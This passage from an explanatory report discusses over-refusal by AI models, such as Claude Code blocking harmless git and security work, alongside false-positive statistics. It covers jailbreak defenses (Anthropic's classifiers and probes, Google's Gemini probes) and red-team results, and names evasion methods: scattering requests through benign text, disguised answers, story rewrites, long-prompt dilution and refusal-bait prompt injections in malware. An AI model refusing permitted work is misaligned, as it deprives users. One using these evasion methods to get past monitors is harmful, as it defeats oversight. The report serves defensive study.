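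Biologists face similar limits. After the August update, Fable 5 still hands questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that refusals disrupt legitimate work, and quotes a bioengineer who described his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Newer tests, such as the benchmark in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, try to measure both kinds of error by checking whether models refuse dangerous biology questions while answering safe ones.

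Individual complaints show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how Claude Code refused to look for interesting patterns in new settings for git, a common programming tool. SC Media counted more than 30 complaints on GitHub in April 2026 about Claude Code flagging apparently harmless content. Calculating an error rate from these complaints would require knowing how many people used the product, and users who had no trouble had no reason to complain.

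### Checking who the user is

Anyone can type "I am authorized", so the claim is weak evidence that a request is legitimate. A verified identity is stronger evidence because it changes the base rate of attacks. Suppose one in 100 anonymous requests for a working exploit comes from an attacker, compared with one in 10,000 such requests from verified professionals. If a company's threshold for blocking a request is a one in 1,000 chance of an attack, it should block the anonymous requests and allow the verified ones, even if the wording is identical.

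Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works on this principle. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they meet certain security requirements. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. The program has three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, according to Anthropic. It is the only level open to individuals.
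- Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and the development of attack tools.
- Specialized Access requires an in-depth review of each organization in collaboration with the US government.

Life scientists can apply for a separate program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions alongside the one for security teams.

Experiences with verification vary. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer complains that Claude Code stopped while he was fixing a security flaw in his own product. He objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of data-retention exemptions, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. These are anecdotes, but the second shows how a wrong block can send a harmless user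 to a product with fewer safeguards.

Verification also helps some adopters more than others. Approved organizations can use the models on their own systems and can apply to provide security services in which only their staff operate the model. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers use themselves, such as a code scanner, so a company building such a product on Claude has to work with the ordinary filters.

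### Attackers who want a refusal

The calculations so far treat false positives as accidents, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 article from the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The attackers put a decoy request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment, which has no effect when the script runs. They apparently hoped an AI code scanner would refuse to continue before reaching the malicious part.

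ESET classifies the trick as a simple prompt injection. It also cites malicious software packages in which attackers put text likely to trigger a refusal before the harmful code. These packages are evidence that attackers expect AI scanners to refuse, but they don't show that any scanner was fooled.

For a malware scanner, a wrong refusal could let an attacker into the network, so *W* may be as large as *M* or larger. By the threshold rule, the scanner's guardrail should block only when an attack is very likely. The operator can also reduce the harm from a refusal by treating it as a warning sign and sending the file to another tool or a human analyst.

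## Defenses that moved from paper to product

Anthropic and Google have each described how they got a jailbreak defense into a product. Anthropic first had to make its classifiers refuse fewer harmless requests and use less computation, and Google had to make its probes work on very long prompts. Both companies deployed their defenses while attackers could still break them.

### Anthropic's rejected prototype

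*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation of Anthropic's system. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer. Both learn from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allows high-school chemistry but forbids content on how to obtain restricted chemicals.

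A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category. Anthropic then translates and rewords the examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list of categories and generates new examples.

The output classifier has to work on unfinished text, because users read the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that likelihood passes a threshold.

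Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

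The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and Anthropic acknowledged that such a system might not be practical to deploy. A filter that refuses so much will stop many attacks just by being strict, so the contest was weak evidence about any version customers could use.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the result came from a programming error that a better classifier would not have fixed. Participants kept receiving up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

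The test required ten answers because of Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use this for a rough model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a weapon takes ten steps and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is:

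0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The steps are probably not independent, because a trick that works on one question often works on similar ones. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, but it explains why a company might deploy a classifier that sometimes fails.

### The 2025 version

To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. They also switched the classifiers' base model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to reduce cost. The new version refused about 1.74% of traffic, with rules that again covered all four kinds of weapon.

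The better-known figure for the 2025 version is an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers behind it had rules covering only chemical weapons, so part of the improvement from 44% reflects a narrower task. Sharma and colleagues measured the increase on 5,000 conversations, where it amounted to 19 more refusals and was not statistically significant. The same classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and, in automated tests, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

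In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of its Constitutional Classifiers that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader made the task easier than a real attack in one respect, by telling participants at once whether an answer was good enough.

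Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind in May 2025, three months after they had failed in public. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without the classifiers until April 2026. A defense can therefore protect customers for almost a year without covering everyone who uses the model.

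### The January 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues began their work on the next generation by attacking the old one. They found that attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer. Both methods made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find methods that reduced performance less.

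They changed the system in three steps:

1. They replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found less than half as many serious flaws per attempt, but the system cost 50% more to run.
2. They put a smaller classifier in front of it to form a cascade. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
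3. They replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe. For suspicious exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving them weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

The probe needed special training to work on text as the model writes it. A single harmless token can get a high score by chance, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens. In training, they also gave the most weight to the places where the probe's harm score was highest. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to give high scores to harmless openings because some answers that begin that way later become harmful.

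The table compares the four designs. A serious flaw is one that let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
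| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system needs 40 times less computation, but their baseline is the exchange classifier, which needs the most computation of the four. Compared with the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold (100 divided by 3.5), which is still enough to cut the overhead from 23.7% to about 1%.

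The improvement in refusals depends even more on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38%, a 2025 estimate based on 5,000 conversations, to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own implementation of the previous generation, which makes the drop only about 32%. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final system.

Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some of the flagged queries were presumably real attacks, so the false positive rate should be a little below 0.05%.

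### A month of shadow deployment

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Refusals are so rare that companies need this much traffic to compare systems. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a system that refuses 0.05% would refuse two or three, and one that refuses 0.073% would refuse three or four, which is too close to tell them apart. In a million conversations, the difference would be clear, at about 500 refusals versus 730. A badly chosen threshold also does no damage during the trial, because users still get their answers.

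A shadow deployment can't show how people respond to being blocked, because it blocks no one. Attackers have no reason to change their wording, and harmless users have nothing to complain about. It also doesn't show which flags were correct unless someone reviews them. Anthropic therefore still needed people to attack the system.

### How much harder the new system is to break

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. Its rate of flaws per attempt is the lowest of the four designs, but a rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the last generation, the expected number of flaws would be:

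13 / 695,000 × 198,000 ≈ 3.7

If testers find flaws independently and at a constant rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is:

P(0 or 1) = e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The last generation's rate is also an estimate, based on 13 flaws, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to about 15%. The result suggests that the new system is harder to break, but it doesn't meet the 5% standard that researchers usually apply. By the simpler calculation, testers would have had to find only one flaw in about 254,000 attempts to meet that standard.

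The evidence that the probe improved on the cascade of two classifiers is much weaker. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found 1.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The evidence better supports the conclusion that adding the probe saved a lot of computation without making the system noticeably easier to break.

The calculation also doesn't account for differences between the tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading guides, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the final result more impressive. But attempts are not independent, because one person may spend thousands of them refining a single idea. The systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little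 because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

No one in the paid program found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the cascade of two classifiers. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system has a similar record in the paid program, so that record doesn't show whether it would withstand expert attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, for example, got past classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

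### Upkeep after release

Anthropic has since applied the same approach to cyberattacks, where it had to repair a classifier in public. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that governments, outside companies and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours testing and did not find a universal jailbreak.

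Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

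Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. This quick repair also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic had less than three weeks to make it, whereas it had spent months comparing options before choosing its final January 2026 system.

Reducing false positives also takes ongoing work. Before the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. The balance between safety and false positives then changes with the next model. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it is better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch,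 but they still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

Anthropic also checks conversations after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the company has used since June. After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

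On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks requests. It is easier to accept for a check that ranks conversations for reviewers, because users whose harmless conversations are flagged still get an answer.

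### Why Gemini's first probes failed on long prompts

Google's researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks without using much compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes that read the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. The probes worked reasonably well on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several complete programs.

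The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the system flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is:

(100 × 10 − 400 × 1) / 500 = +1.2

The system flags the prompt, but if the attacker puts the same request into a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1 and the prompt passes. In Google's tests, this kind of probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

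An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in the average. It still missed 88% of the long attacks, because hundreds of thousands of small weights can add up to more than a few large ones.

The first new design, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so surrounding a harmful request with harmless text doesn't lower the request's score. But a long prompt offers many more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by mistake, the chance of a false alarm is 0.05% for a 500-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. In the tests, one MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and another flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

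The researchers chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A single odd token is then less likely to trigger it, but a harmful passage still stands out. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best, to try about 2,500 designs. The best of these did about as well as their own.

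| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
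| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines these results with others and reflects what Google wanted from a product. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, while one on a harmless cybersecurity question counts less than half as much. Another design might have ranked first under different weights.

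Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Developers would face this cost again with each new model, because each one needs new probes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower weighted errors than any probe, so the results don't support the researchers' claim that one version of their new probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The results better fit the paper's more modest claim that the best probes come close to these models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

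### Pairing the probe with a language model

Google's researchers then combined the selected probe with a language model that judges prompts by a written instruction. The system passes prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every prompt. The margins of error are wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

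Anthropic's cascade works differently from Google's because its probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't block one. Google's design avoids a second check on obvious attacks, but it also leaves the probe's confident mistakes uncorrected.

The probes could still be fooled. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and even Flash missed 21%. This was a fairly weak test, since the attacker wrote each story once and got no feedback from the probe. Google deployed probes even though the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

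The researchers don't say which design Google runs in Gemini, what thresholds it uses, or whether a language model gives a second opinion. They also don't report how many live requests the probes flag. Anthropic gives more detail on all of these except the exact thresholds.

### What the adopted defenses have in common

Anthropic and Google each started with a narrow set of harms, Anthropic with certain weapons and Google with cyberattacks. A narrow target makes it easier to keep refusals rare, but this works less well for cyberattacks because the forbidden requests resemble everyday programming.

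Both also used real traffic. Google trained its probes on requests from one of its products and tested them on requests from another, after removing personal information. Anthropic used Claude.ai conversations in 2025 and a month of live traffic for the final system. A university researcher can use public chat logs, but those logs contain few prompts of 900,000 tokens. Attention probes did very well in Google's additional tests on public datasets, where training and test prompts were similar. A researcher with only those datasets would have had no reason to suspect that these probes miss most attacks in long prompts.

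The part of each system that takes the least compute depends on access to the model's internal states, which companies that build on Claude or Gemini don't have.

It is less clear that all of these defenses were tested by paid attackers. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first contest and $55,000 after the public demonstration, and it now runs a program for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. Google reports only automated attacks in its paper, although it has an internal team that attacks Gemini.

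Both projects needed many engineers. Of the 29 people who wrote the January 2026 Anthropic paper, 15 worked on infrastructure or monitoring. Google's paper has seven authors, who thank 15 other people by name for adding probes to Gemini. A university research group rarely has 15 engineers to turn its code into a service, so a company would have to assign its own.

Anthropic had already measured all four designs on live traffic by the time Cunningham and colleagues published. Their paper describes a defense that the company had built for its own use, so this work also didn't go neatly from paper to product.

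Outside research mostly contributed components, which a count of complete defenses would miss. The design Google selected averages over short runs of tokens, a method from an earlier paper by other researchers. It also uses an attention probe, an idea from an earlier paper that two of the Google researchers co-wrote with others. Zhang and colleagues credit several earlier studies for the idea behind self-assessment, including work by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit.

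Classifiers and probes are also easier to introduce than defenses that change how a developer trains the model. A company can run a classifier in shadow deployment, adjust its threshold and remove it if it causes trouble. A method such as the instruction hierarchy becomes part of the model, so the company has to compare whole models to see the method's effect. Outsiders also have a harder time tracing such a method, because the finished product has no separate part to identify.

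Two successes aren't enough to determine which of these common features were necessary. We would also need comparable accounts of defenses that companies tried and dropped, which they have little reason to publish. Sharma and colleagues disclosed the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but only alongside a better version. Google's researchers published the results of several probes that failed, which is unusually helpful.

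The developers also produced nearly all of this evidence about their own systems, and they decide what counts as a failure. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. The researcher had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, but in Anthropic's view a true jailbreak must also get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. That definition suits Anthropic's threat model, but it is narrower than the one in most research papers, where any forbidden answer counts as a successful attack.

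## What practitioners say stops them

Most companies that use language models can't assign a team of engineers to a jailbreak defense, as Anthropic and Google could, and they rarely publish which defenses they considered and rejected. Interviews and surveys provide some of this information. In them, practitioners seldom describe testing a defense and rejecting it. More often, they had never looked for one because it was nobody's job and they saw little threat. The researchers didn't ask why a team hadn't used a particular jailbreak defense, so the results don't show why a given product doesn't use SmoothLLM, for example.

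### Studies from before chatbots

The older studies concern adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that fool a model, corrupt its training data or extract information from it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Ten organizations said that poisoned training data was the attack that would hurt them most. Only two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model and the attack most similar to a jailbreak. The sample had no startups and many organizations in security-sensitive fields such as health care, so the average company was probably even less prepared.

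Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, looked for the reasons. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork, without mentioning security, and interviewed each for about 80 minutes. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defense. Mink and colleagues found three barriers:

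- Participants had little reason or opportunity to learn. Their employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing. Research papers were hard to read and harder to use, and one participant said that reproducing their results "is never straightforward".
- They couldn't assess the risk. Only one tested models against attacks before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. One participant, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers. In fact, an attacker can develop adversarial examples just by sending queries.
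- Their organizations rewarded other goals. Participants mentioned short deadlines, the cost of experts and the loss of accuracy that some defenses cause. One said that a bank would not accept less accurate predictions, because they would cost it money.

Several participants said they would look for a defense in the software libraries or cloud platforms they already used. Code released with a research paper doesn't meet that need because someone has to adapt and maintain it.

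Only the participant who worked for a defense contractor recalled a task that explicitly required protection against such attacks. He said his team saw them all the time. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, similarly found that the number of defenses an organization had depended on its exposure to threats or on how likely it thought it was to become a target. Some of the companies without defenses may therefore have judged their risk correctly.

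Mink and colleagues, who don't claim that their sample is representative, interviewed people who built predictive models, for example to forecast sales. The only people who use a sales forecast may be the company's own staff. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worried little about attacks because outsiders had little access to their models. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot that is open to the public.

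### Teams that deploy language models

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of other practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Both were conducted between April and November 2025. The interviewed teams put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, which they mostly got by limiting what the agent could do. One team's agent, for example, writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system. About half of the surveyed systems mainly served the company's own employees, who have less reason to attack them and whom the company can identify.

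Two thirds of the systems Pan and colleagues surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond, so a guardrail that adds half a second would make no practical difference to them. Latency can't explain why these teams would leave one out. Their sample leans toward the researchers' professional networks and companies willing to talk, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates for the industry.

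Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organizations who monitor computer networks for attacks and had experience with language models. The study is useful here because it compares the safeguards people recommended with the ones they ran:

- Almost all brought up retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents before the model answers, as a way to reduce made-up answers. One participant used it.
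- They proposed fine-tuning, or further training of a model on their own data. None had done it, and some said they lacked the data and the expertise.
- Almost all agreed that running models on their own servers would prevent leaks of customer data. But 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services for this work.
- Most wanted a person to check the model's output, and this was one safeguard that participants did describe as normal practice.

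These safeguards mainly address mistakes, leaks and excessive trust in the model, so the study doesn't measure the use of jailbreak defenses. It does show that an interest in security isn't enough to get safeguards adopted. The participants defend networks for a living, and many raised prompt injection without being asked, yet they ran few of the technical safeguards they favored. Many felt that competition left their organizations little choice but to adopt language models anyway.

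Surveys of guardrail use in 2026 are hard to find, and "guardrail" has several meanings. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), guardrails are controls on how programmers use AI, such as automated code checks. Of its 50 respondents, 24 said their organization had clear guidelines for AI tools, and 23 reported informal arrangements or no monitoring. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) also concerns software development and describes companies that give agents narrow tasks, such as analyzing logs, and have people or tests check the results.

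Companies can also test too late to change much. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with testers. Eleven said testing began only after developers had built the system, and four said it sometimes came just before release. One tester said his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another described a flaw in the system's basic design that the defenders could not fix. Just before release, a company can still add a filter, but retraining the model would delay the launch. Late testing therefore probably favors guardrails over defenses that change the model, regardless of which works better.

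An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety. The engineer's reasoning was that regulators would go after the worst offender, while the safest company would give its customers a worse product. This is one person's account, and more than half of the study's participants had tested AI for less than a year. Several were university researchers.

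### Who can install which defense

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models and 14 did no training of their own, so most could not install a defense that needs the model's weights.

| Defense | Application builder on a closed model | Company that runs an open model | Developer of the model | Work when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder, spotlighting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Retest the wording |
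| RPO | Yes, with a string found on another model | Yes | Yes | Retest, and perhaps search for a new string |
| SmoothLLM | Yes, but pays for every copy | Yes | Yes | Retest the settings |
| Perplexity filter, Llama Guard, BERT-type detector | Yes, as a separate program | Yes | Yes | Little for input checks; retest output checks |
| Instruction hierarchy, deliberative alignment | Mostly no, though some developers offer limited fine-tuning | Yes, with training data and staff | Yes | Repeat the training |
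| Circuit breakers | No | Yes, with training data and staff | Yes | Repeat the training |
| Activation probe | No | Yes | Yes | Train a new probe |

An application builder could get around most of the "no" entries by switching to an open model, but few do. Only three of the 20 teams used one, and their reasons included the cost of heavy traffic and rules against sharing sensitive data. Teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning takes a lot of work, which they have to repeat when a new model version comes out. Even prompts can depend on how one model behaves. Some teams kept an old model running beside the new one because the upgrade would have broken their agent.

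A model developer can install everything in the table, but has to fit a training defense into a process that also teaches the model to write code, follow instructions and refuse some requests. If the defense makes the model worse at any of these, the developer has to find out why, adjust the training, and then do the same for the next model. A method tested on one finished model in a paper may therefore take months of work to put into a product.

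*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) proposes that a model's developer publish a few special tokens with the model. Application builders would put these tokens before the input when security matters more than the best possible answer. The paper tested the idea against prompt injection on four small models. Builders could switch the defense on and off, but only if the developer decided to supply the tokens.

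Providers and their customers may each expect the other to take care of security. Ten of the organizations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. But providers often leave the choice of guardrails to the customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that consumer agents come with guardrails, while platforms for building agents leave them to users. The index found no documented guardrails for 9 of 30 agents.

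### Upkeep and responsibility

*Persona Guardrail* describes Uber's own guardrail, which checks whether each request and answer fits the purpose of a particular agent, such as booking rides. Uber ruled out closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic because sending each check to an outside server took too long. A fine-tuned classifier did well on the agents in its training data but worse on new ones, and would have needed retraining as the agents changed.

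Uber then compared five open models. The one it chose let through 15% of a general set of attacks, the most of the five, but approved at least 99% of legitimate requests. The smallest model let through 11% of the attacks and approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Another let through 7% of the attacks and approved at least 96% of legitimate requests, but took 150 ms, compared with 95 ms for Uber's choice. Uber accepted weaker detection to get more speed and fewer wrong blocks, and that choice is better evidence of its priorities than an interview answer would be.

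Uber's engineers revise the guardrail's written rules when an agent gets a new feature, an attack appears or a reviewer confirms a mistake. They follow a fixed procedure:

1. They copy the current rules and edit the copy, so that the live version stays unchanged.
2. They test the copy on three sets of examples: clear cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. These exclude the examples that prompted the change.
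3. A person reviews the result.
4. The new rules run in shadow deployment, then on a limited share of live requests.
5. If something goes wrong, the engineers restore the old rules.

Uber also logs every decision with the agent's name and the version of the rules, so that engineers can work out why the guardrail blocked a customer. The log doesn't show whether the decision was right, so Uber estimates error rates by having a stronger model judge samples of traffic. People settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements. By Uber's own figures, the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block. Uber's tests cover only users who attack the agent directly.

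Smaller companies may not have enough examples to follow such a procedure. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the summary of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, says that teams start with almost no labeled attacks. Once the guardrail is live, real attacks are too rare and irregular to keep it up to date. Bolloju's team generates artificial attacks instead, and releases a retrained classifier only if it still catches enough of them and stays within a limit on false positives. Someone then has to sort through a large number of machine-generated findings.

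Every new language adds more testing, because even a good detector can miss translated attacks, as the Security Cube tests showed. If a company had five agents, each working in four languages, and wanted Uber's three test sets for each combination, it would need 60 sets and would have to rerun them after every change to the model or the rules.

Someone also has to be accountable for failures, and practitioners don't agree on who. A security chief asked Thurner and colleagues, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the analyst's manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. Mink and colleagues' participants named security programmers, web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Adding a guardrail can make responsibility harder to assign. If a bank buys a model from one company and a filter from another, and a customer gets past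 both, each supplier can blame the other or the way the bank set up its chatbot.

### Whether companies have reason to care

In *Jailbreaking*, an undated post for the security company Blue41, Van hamme writes, "Companies do not care about jailbreaking." He partly agrees with them. He argues that serious attackers can more easily download an open model with its safeguards already removed, or fine-tune a commercial one until it stops refusing. He adds that a jailbreak reveals little that people can't find with a search engine or in a textbook.

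The second point no longer holds for the most capable models. The reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led to export controls and took the model off the market for almost three weeks. But those consequences fell on Anthropic, the model's developer. A shop may suffer some embarrassment if its assistant recites public information about explosives, but the model developer's safeguards already cover the worst cases.

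A shop with numbers similar to those in the earlier example of a shopping assistant with 10 million requests a day has little to gain from a jailbreak defense, and so no reason to read papers on them. At the invented costs used there, even the filter with 0.05% false positives lost the shop about $5,000 a day in sales and saved it $950, not counting maintenance.

A company that nobody attacks may still want a guardrail to block harmless requests that have nothing to do with its agent's job. Uber's guardrail also blocks these requests, because answering them can confuse customers or produce mistakes. In Uber's benchmark, a general language-model judge caught 57% of them and the guardrail caught 93.5%. Papers on jailbreak defenses rarely measure this benefit.

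Van hamme's own reply is that the risk grows as companies let models handle payments, email and software. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds and each successful jailbreak cost $200, the same filter would save $19,000 and cost $5,000 a day. A shop with a thousandth of that traffic would gain only about $5,100 a year, which might not cover the upkeep. The money would probably also attract more attackers. Agents already have access to valuable information. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the deployed systems retrieve confidential data.

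The recorded incidents support this reply more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of 30 agents. The documented incidents involve prompt injection and are concentrated in agents that browse the web. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Microsoft's security response team also counts indirect prompt injection among the most common techniques in real incidents.

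Even a company that fears a jailbroken agent may have a better option than a jailbreak defense. The shop can program its payment system to reject any refund above the price of the order. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gives its agent only the permissions of the person using it, so a user who jailbreaks the agent gains no access to other people's data. These limits don't stop a model from producing dangerous text, but that problem mainly concerns the developers of the most capable models, who are also the ones able to install every defense in the table.

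## How research is rewarded, and proposals to change it

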